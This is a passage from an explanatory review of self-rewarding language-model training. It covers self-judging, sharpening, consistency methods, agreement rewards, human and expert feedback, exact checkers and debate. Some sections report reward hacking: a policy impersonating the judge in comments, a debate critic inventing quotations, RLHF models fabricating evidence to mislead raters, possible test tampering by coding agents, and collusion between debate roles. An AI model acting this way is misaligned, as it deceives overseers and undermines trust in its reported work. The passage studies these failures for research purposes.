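Grading hardly helped on trivia at any model size. A model that has learned the wrong date for a battle will probably accept that date when it checks the answer, since there is nothing to work out. On sudoku, only the largest models could judge answers well enough to benefit, even though checking a finished grid only means looking for repeated numbers. Song and colleagues suggest that pretraining data contains many checks of mathematics but few of sudoku. A model can therefore learn nothing from its own judgments on a task that is easy to check in principle.

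When models graded each other's answers, stronger judges produced larger gaps, while answers from stronger models produced smaller ones because their errors were harder to spot. In self-rewarding training, the same updates change both the judge and the answers, so the gap can shrink even if the judge gets better.

### Why the gains run out

When Song and colleagues repeatedly trained Qwen-1.5 models on answers the models had accepted, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. The rate was about the same at every size from 7 to 72 billion parameters. These experiments used fine-tuning and reinforcement learning instead of DPO, but the timing resembles that of the plateaus in several self-rewarding results.

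After the first round, accuracy in the two smaller models rose by more than the gap could explain, because they had learned to present answers in the required format. Comparing scores before and after training would have made this gain look like self-improvement, though it had nothing to do with judging.

The answers also became less varied. The researchers measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is right. It rose for small k but fell for large k, so the models answered correctly more often but lost some of their rarer correct answers.

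Suppose that 5% of a model's answers to a hard question are correct. A set of 32 samples then has an 81% chance of including at least one correct answer. If the judge fails to recognise the correct answers and training reduces their share to 0.5%, that chance drops to 15%. Later rounds then have few correct answers to reward, even if the judge improves.

### Sharpening

Huang and colleagues use the term *sharpening* for any process that shifts a model's probability towards the answers that the model itself scores highest. The score could be a prompted judge's grade, but most of their theory uses the log-probability that the model assigns to the whole answer.

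A model may rarely produce the answer to which it assigns the highest probability, because it writes one word at a time. Suppose it begins with "First" 60% of the time and "Since" 40% of the time. "First" has two equally likely continuations, while "Since" has only one. Picking the most likely word at each step then produces an answer with a probability of 30%, although the answer beginning with "Since" has a probability of 40%. The model can easily calculate the probability of a given answer, but finding the most probable of all possible answers is computationally hard in general.

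Huang and colleagues tested whether these more probable answers were any better by sampling 50 answers to each question and keeping the one with the highest log-probability. Across seven models and six tasks, this often beat picking the most likely word at each step. With Phi-3.5-Mini, correct solutions to mathematics problems were noticeably more probable than incorrect ones. Log-probability can therefore be a useful guide to correctness, though not a guaranteed one.

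Training can build this preference into the policy. If the reward is log π_t and the latest policy serves as the reference, the exact solution behind DPO becomes:

π_{t+1} ∝ π_t · exp( (log π_t) / β ) = π_t^(1 + 1/β)

With β = 1, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to one. Here is what happens to a question with two possible answers:

| Round | Favoured answer | Other answer |
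|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.04 |

The numbers are the same whichever answer is right. The shift also accelerates, because each round squares the odds between two answers, whereas under a fixed scorer each round multiplies them by the same factor.

Sharpening can still raise average accuracy. Suppose a model faces 100 such questions, gives its favoured answer to each with a probability of 0.60, and favours the right answer on 70 of them. Its expected accuracy starts at 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54%, reaches 68% after three rounds, and approaches 70% as the model becomes certain of its favourites. It can't rise any further, because the model then gets the other 30 questions wrong nearly every time. If the model had favoured the right answer on only 40 questions, sharpening would have lowered its accuracy from 48% towards 40%.

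### What the guarantees establish

*Why Self-Rewarding Works*, by Fu and colleagues, analyses repeated training with this log-probability reward and a DPO-style loss. Its results depend on how confident the starting policy is, which the paper measures with:

κ₀ = average over prompts of 1 / π₀(favourite answer)

If the favourite answer to every prompt has a probability of 1%, κ₀ is 100. Long answers make κ₀ large even when each word has a high probability. If every favourite answer is 100 words long and each word has a probability of 95%, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.6%, so κ₀ is about 170.

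A single round can fail if κ₀ is large compared with the number of training pairs, n. Failure here means that the trained policy gives its favourite answer a probability of at most one half. Leaving out constants and smaller factors, Fu and colleagues prove that in the hardest cases:

chance of failure after one round ≥ √( κ₀ · log|Π| / n )

|Π| is the number of policies that training could choose from. Their main theorem covers T rounds, with n new pairs in each, and counts a failure whenever the favourite's probability is at most 1 − δ:

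chance of failure ≤ 1/(γδ√n) · [ 1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2) ]

Here γ measures how far the favourite is ahead of the runner-up, and c is the favourite's lowest probability across all prompts and rounds. The term with κ₀ shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. Fu and colleagues conclude that repeated self-rewarding overcomes a poor starting model.

If n = 10,000, c = 0.01 and κ₀ = 64, the expression in square brackets is 10 + 8 = 18 after one round. It falls to 12.4 after two rounds and 10.7 after three, but never below 10.

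The theorem shows that more data in each round tightens the bound, but not that more rounds make up for a weak starting model. Since c is the lowest confidence on any prompt in any round, including the start, κ₀ can never exceed 1/c. The term that shrinks with more rounds is therefore never larger than the term that remains, so extra rounds can at most halve the bound. A poor starting model also continues to affect the bound through c.

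In this theorem, a policy succeeds if it is confident, whether or not its answers are correct. A policy that answered "7" to every question with complete certainty would succeed. Huang and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which the trained policy must settle on the answer that the starting model favoured, but that answer can also be wrong.

The theorem does not cover a prompted judge, because the judge's grades need not follow the policy's log-probabilities. Suppose the policy gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.60 and the right one 0.40, but its judge scores the right answer one point higher. With β = 1, an ideal round of training raises the right answer's probability to 64%. Using the policy's log-probabilities as rewards would instead lower it to 31%. If the judge scored the wrong answer one point higher, the right answer would fall to 20%. The proof does not establish which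 answer a judge is more likely to prefer, and measurements of the generation-verification gap suggest that this depends on the task and the model.

### When a model's own labels disagree

A model trained with DPO can judge answers either by grading them when prompted or through the implicit reward that DICE used. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, compared the two methods during self-rewarding training of Mistral-7B. In every round, the two methods disagreed on about half of the pairs, as often as they would by chance.

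If the two make independent errors, a disagreement rate of 50% means at least one is no better than chance. The prompted judge seems to be the weaker. On RewardBench, it was right about 50% of the time, and a judge based on the instruction-tuned version of Mistral was right about 60%. Both scores are much lower than those of Yuan and colleagues' 70-billion-parameter judge, though the tests differ.

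Training the instruction-tuned model on its own grades produced only a brief real improvement. The win rates below are on AlpacaEval 2.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding: ordinary win rate | 16.1 | 26.1 | 27.2 | 28.4 |
| Self-rewarding: length-controlled win rate | 23.5 | 26.7 | 24.8 | 24.0 |
| Self-rewarding: answer length | 1,549 | 1,916 | 2,446 | 2,871 |
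| Consistency method: length-controlled win rate | 22.1 | 28.8 | 34.8 | 35.0 |

The ordinary win rate kept rising, but correcting for length removed most of the gain. By the third round, the model had lost nearly all of its length-controlled improvement.

Zhou and colleagues propose the consistency method in the last row as a remedy. It trains the two internal judges to give similar verdicts and runs DPO only on pairs where they agree. It also averages the prompted judge's verdicts over two sets of instructions and both orders of the answers, and penalises length in later rounds.

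When a model judges responses in two ways, agreement between them helps only if they make different mistakes. If each is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, they are right on 84% of the pairs where they agree. Training them to agree might just make them share more mistakes, since both depend on the same weights.

That does not seem to have happened here. On RewardBench, the instruction-tuned model's judgments became more accurate over the rounds on pairs where its two judges agreed. The consistency method also raised the ordinary Mistral model's length-controlled win rate to 24.9%, compared with 15.9% for training with an external reward model. But the researchers measured accuracy only on pairs where the method gave a usable verdict, so the RewardBench results don't cover every pair.

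Removing either the consistency training or the selection of agreed pairs from the final round lowered the win rate by about 2 points. The full round had raised the win rate by more than 6 points, so neither component alone accounts for most of the improvement.

*CREAM* (2024) instead adds to self-rewarding training a regularisation term that encourages the implicit rewards from successive rounds to agree. The table shows a Llama 3 model's average score on five tests of science, social reasoning and mathematics.

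| Training | Start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted self-judge | 80.2 | 77.6 | 77.2 |
| Implicit reward | 80.2 | 81.0 | 80.7 |
| Implicit reward with consistency term | 80.2 | 81.7 | 83.4 |

Training on the prompted judge's labels lowered the scores on four of the five tests. The implicit reward helped slightly at first, but scores fell on four tests in the second round, while the consistency term led to further gains on all five. But agreement between rounds is only indirect evidence that a label is right, because a bias that persists through training also produces consistent labels.

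### When the answers grow alike

DPO learns from the contrast between a winning answer and a losing one. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that this contrast faded as Llama 3.1 8B trained on its own grades. Over four rounds, the gap between the scores GPT-4o-mini gave to winners and losers shrank to about a ninth of its original size. The model's internal representations of the two answers also became more similar.

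The direction of the DPO update is the gradient of log π(y_w) minus the gradient of log π(y_l). If the two answers differ only in their last sentence, the contributions of the earlier words cancel and only the last sentence affects the update. Wang and colleagues prove a bound on this difference that depends on how far apart the model's internal representations of the two answers are, and argue that the learning signal vanishes as the answers converge.

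The shrinking score difference could mean that even the model's worst answers have become good, or that the self-judge can no longer tell which answers are better. It does not by itself show that something has gone wrong, but in either case the model would learn little from another round of training on such pairs. In the same study, a model that simply imitated its highest-rated answers improved its length-controlled win rate from 8.7% to 9.6% in two rounds, then fell to 6.6% by the fourth.

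Their remedy restores the contrast by taking answers from models at different stages of training. For each prompt, the current and original models each write seven answers, and the lowest-scoring of all fourteen becomes the loser. DPO on these pairs then produces a temporary "future" model, which writes seven more answers. If one scores higher than the current winner, it becomes the new winner. The current model then trains on the improved pairs, and the future model is discarded.

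Two rounds of this method used about as much computation as four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding. Llama 3.1 8B reached an AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 29.4% using this method, compared with 19.7% using the ordinary one. On Arena-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B scored 34.4, compared with 21.5.

The current policy assigns all the scores, so pairing new answers with old ones can reinforce a habit it overrates, as in Mutual-Taught. A larger contrast between answers gives the policy more to learn from but doesn't make the labels more accurate.

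### Does a model favour its own writing?

Language-model judges often show *self-preference bias*, meaning they rate their own writing more highly than others would. This is a serious problem when a judge compares its own answers with another model's. In ordinary self-rewarding training, however, all the candidates come from the same policy, so a bonus applied equally to all of them doesn't change their ranking. If two answers deserve 6 and 4 and each gets two extra points, the first still ranks higher, 8 to 6.

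The bonus matters once scores bunch at the top of the scale, as they began to do in meta-rewarding training. Song and colleagues found that 10 was the most common score for every model they tested with a ten-point scale.

A bonus can also vary between answers. If a judge gives more credit to phrasing that the policy often uses, its grades will partly follow the policy's log-probabilities, and training will sharpen the policy towards its usual style. Wang and colleagues' method could also introduce self-preference in another way, because it compares the current model's answers with the original model's.

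### Rewarding agreement instead of judging

Some recent methods use no judge. They sample several answers to a problem, treat the most common final answer as correct, and reward every solution that reached it. Unlike a prompted judge's score, this reward does not depend on the reasoning and can never favour a minority answer. It is closer to the log-probability reward, which also favours answers the policy already tends to produce. It works only when a program can compare the final answers. Researchers usually combine it with reinforcement learning instead of DPO.

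Training on this reward often helps at first and then collapses, with agreement rising while accuracy falls. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) examines why the collapse seems to depend on the number of training problems. Ding cites experiments by He and colleagues (2026) in which training on up to 128 problems was stable, but training on 512 or more consistently led to reward hacking.

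Ordinary sharpening cannot explain this, since it pushes the model towards whichever answer it already favours on each problem. Ding attributes the effect to parameters shared across problems. Suppose the model leans towards "yes" on half of a set of yes-or-no problems and towards "no" on the other half. At first, the two halves' effects on its general bias towards "yes" cancel out. Then chance produces a few more rewarded "yes" answers, and the bias grows slightly. The problems where the model leans towards "yes" now increase the bias more strongly, while those where it leans only weakly towards "no" counteract it less, so the bias keeps growing.

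With more problems, training returns to each one less often, so the policy takes longer to become confident in its answer to that problem. Training on any problem also pushes the shared bias, which therefore has more time to take over. In one of Ding's simulations, the tipping point was about 536 problems. Above that number, the policy usually ended up giving the same answer to every problem, and accuracy fell to chance even though the initial majority had been right on 80% of the problems.

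Ding tested the explanation on a small Transformer that had to decide whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. One version of the network reversed its answer whenever the two halves of the input were swapped, which made a general bias towards one answer impossible. That version never collapsed, but adding a shared bias back made it collapse. A reward for keeping "yes" and "no" balanced stopped the network from giving one answer to everything, but accuracy still fell to chance because another shared pattern, unrelated to the task, came to determine its answers.

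The tipping point depends on the voting rule, so it does not apply to a prompted judge, but the underlying mechanism might. A habit such as opening with a compliment can earn reward on every prompt, while the correct date of a battle earns reward only on questions about that battle.

In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, Hwang and Hwang (2026) tested whether encouraging varied answers could prevent the collapse. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 128 competition problems, chosen so that the model's most common answer was initially wrong on half of them. Without a remedy, 66% to 79% of the initially undecided problems collapsed onto a single answer within 200 steps.

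The remedy was a bonus for rare answers, equal to a coefficient times −log of the answer's share of the group. Suppose seven of eight samples agree and the coefficient is 0.6. Each majority answer gets 1 + 0.08 = 1.08, while the other answer gets 1.25 and therefore becomes more likely. With a coefficient of 0.4, the majority answers would still score higher, 1.05 to 0.83.

At 0.6, the bonus reduced the share of collapsed problems to at most 2%. It failed when added after GRPO had divided the rewards by their spread. In the example, that division roughly triples the majority's advantage, so the same bonus is too small.

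| | Average accuracy | At least one of 32 answers right | Accuracy when an outside model picks one of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 35.4% | not reported | 60.3% |
| Agreement reward | 48.1% | 56.1% | 52.6% |
| Agreement reward with bonus | 36.5% | 71.0% | 56.9% |

Training on agreement raised average accuracy from 35.4% to 48.1%, close to the 50% that perfect sharpening would reach on these problems. Adding the bonus lost most of that gain but kept more correct answers among the samples. Hwang and Hwang prove that, in their model of a single problem, a bonus that treats all answers alike cannot change which one is most probable. It can keep a correct minority answer available, but choosing that answer takes a signal that distinguishes right from wrong. When a separately trained reward model chose the answers, the untrained policy did better than either trained one.

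## Information from outside the loop

An outside signal is information about answer quality that comes from neither the policy nor a judge trained on its outputs. Examples include human labels, known solutions, test results and the reward model that Hwang and Hwang used to pick answers. A reward model retrained on the policy's answers can still carry an outside signal if people labelled those answers, because the information comes from the labels.

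### Finding the outside signal

Many pipelines described as self-improving use a signal from outside the loop. It can come from whoever wrote the prompts, labelled the answers, chose the settings and checkpoints, or evaluated the result. It can also come from labels used earlier to train the grader.

DICE labels new answers with DPO's implicit reward. Chen and colleagues describe it as working without external feedback, which makes it a good test case.

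| Step in DICE | Where the information comes from |
|---|---|
| Prompts | UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset |
| Labels | An implicit reward learned from UltraFeedback, whose answers GPT-4 had rated, plus some of the original pairs |
| Settings | Scores on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4 Turbo as judge |
| Final evaluation | AlpacaEval 2, and Arena-Hard with a Mistral model as judge |

No new feedback enters during the rounds, so the description is accurate in a narrow sense. But the scorer applies preferences it learned from GPT-4's ratings. Reusing the original pairs made almost no difference to Zephyr's first-round result, so most of the outside information must have come through the implicit reward the model already had. Fresh answers were still essential. When Chen and colleagues trained Zephyr on the old pairs alone, its length-controlled win rate rose only from 12.7% to 13.4% in the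 first round and fell to 5.0% in the second.

These sources differ in how much information they can supply. Ten thousand preference labels contain up to 10,000 bits, whereas choosing the best of eight checkpoints conveys at most three bits. That choice can still matter if it rules out checkpoints where the policy had begun to exploit its judge, as Claude 2's comparisons may have done for Yuan and colleagues. A final evaluation adds no information to training unless developers use the results to make a decision, such as which checkpoint to keep.

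### Human labels in every round

The most direct way to bring in outside information is to have people compare the current policy's answers in each round, as Anthropic and Meta did for Claude and Llama 2. People who notice a new trick, such as flattery or padding, can then reject the answers that use it.

The main obstacle is the time labelling takes. If each of the 20,000 prompts in one round of Dong and colleagues' recipe needs one three-minute comparison, labelling takes 1,000 hours of work per round, and training has to wait for it or continue with older labels. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), current training on tasks without exact checkers relies heavily on expert labels, ratings from language models, or both. The paper warns that offline labelling delays training and can leave the labels increasingly off-policy.

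In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind post, Brown-Cohen and Kenton write that people have no hope of grading AI agents' work quickly, because a single attempt at a task can run to millions of tokens. They expect developers to use current models to grade the next generation. People would then design the grading rules and audit the results instead of labelling answers.

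### Written feedback from an expert

Developers could also get more out of each human judgment. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, considered tasks that an expert can judge well but only a limited number of times. Claude Opus 4.5 stood in for the expert. Claude Haiku 4.5 was both the policy and the starting point for a proxy reward model, which graded most of the answers.

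The policy read a proposal for AI alignment research and wrote a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment. The expert wrote a detailed critique of each plan it saw and scored the plan from 0 to 100. The researchers trained the policy against the proxy, collected new critiques of the policy's latest plans, updated the proxy and repeated the process.

They measured success against a policy trained directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 graded plans and raised the average score by 18 points:

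share of gap recovered = gain from the cheaper method / gain from direct expert training

A method that gained 9 points would therefore recover half the gap. The researchers also trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories, with Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert.

| How the proxy learned to grade | Haiku 4.5, research plans | Qwen3-8B, stories |
|---|---|---|
| The expert's grading prompt only | 39% | 8% |
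| Rubrics based on expert critiques | About 35%, with 30 times fewer expert samples | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on expert critiques and scores | 100%, with 10 times fewer | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer, or 100%, with 3 times fewer |

Fine-tuning the proxy worked much better than giving it better instructions. For Haiku, one of the cheaper versions of fine-tuning started with 3,000 expert samples and added 1,500 in each round. Rubrics did no better than giving the proxy the expert's ordinary grading prompt. Even that baseline used an outside signal, because the researchers asked the expert every 50 to 100 steps whether quality had begun to fall, and kept the checkpoint from before the decline.

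Much of the useful information was in the written critiques. In the story experiment, over-optimisation began within 200 steps in every round when the proxy was trained only on numerical scores. A proxy trained on critiques alone did about as well as one trained on the same amount of data with both critiques and scores. DPO's usual labels lose the information in critiques because they reduce everything a reader noticed about two answers to a single choice.

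The timing of the feedback also mattered. Ye and Benton used the proxy from each successive round to train a new policy from the beginning. The proxy based only on critiques of the starting model's answers could not recover the full gap, but those from the next two rounds could. They also found over-optimisation difficult to reverse. Both results fit Wolf and colleagues' finding that retraining the reward model works best when the policy restarts.

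Opus supplied the feedback and also measured the result, so the experiments would not reveal a policy that had learned to mislead Opus. A human expert might also give less consistent feedback than a model. The researchers ran only one or two seeds per method, and they trained with reinforcement learning, so the savings may differ for DPO.

### Human-written answers as fixed winners

A dataset of good answers can supply outside information without anyone grading the policy's output. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method of this kind called SPIN. In each round, the policy answers prompts from the dataset. SPIN always treats the dataset's answer as the winner and the policy's own answer as the loser. It then trains the policy with essentially the DPO loss, using the previous policy as the reference.

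No scorer chooses the winner, so the policy can't gain by fooling one. The dataset's answer always wins, so any exploit in the policy's answers can appear only on the losing side. But the policy's answer loses even when it is better than the dataset's.

If each round reaches its exact optimum, the new policy is:

π_new ∝ π_old · ( π_data / π_old )^(1/β)

Here π_data is the distribution of answers in the dataset. Suppose 80% of the dataset's answers admit uncertainty, but only 20% of the policy's do. With β = 2, the policy's share rises to 50% after one round, 67% after two and 74% after three. It approaches 80% but never exceeds it. When the two distributions match, the winners and losers look alike on average, so there is nothing left to learn from comparing them.

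SPIN's gains slowed in the same way. It raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on six standard tests from 58.14 to 63.16. The first round added 2.66 points, the second 1.32, and the last two about one point combined. After one round, the model was comparable to one trained with DPO on 62,000 pairs rated by GPT-4. The researchers acknowledge that a fixed set of human answers limits how good the policy can become.

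The winning answers in SPIN's experiment came from UltraChat, a collection of dialogues generated with OpenAI's models, so human quality wasn't the limit. SPIN needed no new feedback, but it still learned from a stronger model's answers. If people had written the answers, most of the effort would have gone into the writing, which usually takes longer than comparing two answers.

### Exact checkers

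For some tasks, a program can supply the outside signal. Ye and Benton list mathematics, logic puzzles, code generation and formalisation (translating mathematics into a language that a computer can verify). The program compares an answer with a known solution, runs tests on code or verifies a proof. *Reflective Paper-to-Code Reproduction Enabled by Fine-Grained Verification* (2025) adds compiler messages, which show whether code is at least valid.

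Once someone has written the solutions or tests, a checker can grade new answers in every round with little extra effort, and a confident tone doesn't affect the grade. In Zhou's experiments, replacing the self-judge's labels with exact ones stopped the policy from learning to make more convincing errors.

A checker covers only what someone has specified. Faulty reasoning can produce a correct final number, and a program can pass its tests yet be impossible to maintain. Brown-Cohen and Kenton also warn that a coding agent might find a way to change the tests. Training on that behaviour would reward the agent for ignoring what the user wanted.

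Developers can try to extend checking to less exact tasks by breaking them into specific criteria. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI used explicit criteria for success, tool use and evaluation to create data and train the policy for Kimi K2, an open-weight model. The survey also describes Baichuan M2, a medical model trained with a simulated patient and generated rubrics. It notes that this reward still depends on people, because the evaluator's definition of a good answer comes from medical records, conversations and the standards behind the rubrics.

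Criteria written by people bring in outside information, but a language model can still misapply them. To correct a self-judge, developers could have it grade answers to problems with known solutions during training and retrain it where its grades are wrong. The corrections would then come from a source the model cannot influence. This would improve its grading of essays or advice only if the gains carried over from the checkable problems. Song and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that they would, since models that could usefully judge their own mathematics often could not do the same for small sudoku puzzles. Mixing checkable and uncheckable tasks in training, as Lanchantin and colleagues did, helps preserve skills on the checkable tasks but doesn't make the labels for the uncheckable ones more accurate.

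The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) considers self-critique more reliable with safeguards such as using different models as critics, filtering out poor critiques and adding external validation where available.

### Debate as help for a weak judge

A judge might also do better if someone pointed out where to look. In the jacket example, a judge that accepts $96 might change its verdict after reading that 20% off $96 leaves $76.80, not $80. It can confirm this with one multiplication, without solving the problem itself.

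Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this idea at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a policy of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The policy wrote a solution as "Alice" and a short critique of it as "Bob". A weaker, frozen model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read both and voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. If six votes went to Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. After training, the model gives users only Alice's first answer, without the debate.

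The outside signal comes from the frozen judge rather than the critic, because the critic has the same weights as the policy. Debate helps by giving the judge information that the policy has but would leave out when arguing for a wrong answer.

For comparison, the researchers trained one policy with the judge alone and another with an exact checker. They evaluated every policy against the correct answers, but used those answers to train only the policy with the checker.

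| Reward during training | Best accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Exact checker | 77.3% |

Debate therefore recovered 2.1 of the 4.7 points between the judge and the checker, or 45%. With the judge alone, accuracy fell after its peak while reward kept rising, and the judge's verdicts became steadily less informative about which answers were right. With debate, the verdicts stayed informative for much longer and accuracy levelled off near its peak. Developers can't tell which checkpoint is best without known answers, so avoiding the decline is more useful than the 2.1-point gain at the peak.

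The policy trained with the judge alone developed blatant tricks, inserting comments in its solutions that impersonated the judge or Bob. These comments appeared in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in nearly all by 60%. The judge's written reasoning shrank from around 3,000 words to 500. The debate-trained policy did not show these habits, although it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

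Two simpler remedies failed. Asking Alice to number her steps lowered peak accuracy and led to a faster decline. Asking the judge to choose the better of two solutions led to faster reward hacking than asking it to grade one at a time. This is a concern for DPO, which depends on this kind of comparison, though the pairs can also come from separate grades.

The researchers ran the judge-only version three times, debate four times with slightly different settings, and the checker once. They report a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak but acknowledge that this is overconfident, because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. Debate also needed more training steps, partly because only half of each batch improved the solutions.

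### What debate requires of the judge

In debate, the critic also has an incentive to exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, the critic, Bob, wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time because the judge favoured length. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy collapsed in these runs. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented the collapse but left less room to explain subtle errors. Telling Bob to be honest and confirm correct solutions made no lasting difference because Bob was rewarded only when Alice lost.

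*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, which tested debate without training on it, identified two conditions for debate to help. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge has to check the critic's claims instead of summarising them.

The second condition failed when Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its written response to fewer than fifty words. Bob then invented quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply brought accuracy almost back to the level of ordinary debate with the stronger judge, although her replies also became more aggressive.

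A critic that can identify correct solutions may still fail to convince the judge. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained Bob with the correct answers. Bob learned to classify solutions reasonably well, but made slow progress when the reward depended on convincing the judge of the right verdict. The judge may have been too inconsistent to learn from or too resistant to changing its verdict.

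The evidence on debate is also mixed. Kenton and colleagues discuss concurrent work by Wells and colleagues in which debate improved a policy's accuracy while the critic increasingly exploited the judge. That experiment used easier problems, which the starting policy could mostly solve, and limited how long the policy could reason. Neither difference has been shown to affect the result.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that both sides must try to win. If the policy had goals of its own before training, its two roles could cooperate to deceive the judge. They see debate more as a way to keep a reasonably well-behaved model from learning bad habits than as a way to catch one that is already deceptive.

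### When no one can grade reliably

All these methods become less dependable when neither people nor programs can tell good answers from bad. People can still label answers, but they may make mistakes that the policy can learn to cause. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to measure this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two tasks whose correct answers they already knew.

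In the first task, a model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Raters had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the second, a model wrote a program, and computer science and engineering students had ten minutes to check it and could run their own tests. The researchers compared each model before and after RLHF. For the reading task, they used one reward model trained on human judgments of similar arguments and another trained on general chat preferences.

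| Change after RLHF | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that raters approved | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Raters' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that raters accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | +18.3 points |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. In the reading task, the trained models invented evidence or selected only what supported their answer. Their programs were harder to read and more likely to pass the raters' simple tests but fail others. With the task-specific reward, the raters were wrong more often than if they had guessed.

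However, these numbers may not be reliable. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs may explain much of the result. The bugs made the training setup unrealistic and especially prone to reward hacking. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people. How strongly ordinary RLHF produces this behaviour remains uncertain.

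The programming experiment would have been a special case even without the bugs, because its reward was based on only the two simplest tests for each problem, to imitate hurried raters. The policy therefore earned no extra reward for handling harder cases.

The reading task's correct answers came from groups of three to five people with no time limit, so people could judge these questions when given enough time. Ye and Benton's method could give experts that time. If a project needs a tenth as many expert judgments, experts can spend ten times as long on each one, for example half an hour instead of three minutes. This is only a partial solution, because more time won't help if nobody has the knowledge to judge the answer.

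Other signals still cover parts of such tasks. A program can test the code in a research report or recalculate its figures, even if it cannot assess the argument. Expert-written answers can serve as fixed winners, but only for work that experts can do. Debate might help a judge find errors it would otherwise miss, but Kenton and colleagues have tested it only on mathematics. They expect a persuasive but unsound argument to be harder to recognise where no objective answer exists.

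Success is also hard to measure in these cases. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest training with small models and using a more powerful judge, kept out of training, as a substitute for ground truth. Liu and colleagues used a similar arrangement, and some policies learned to deceive the stronger judge as well.
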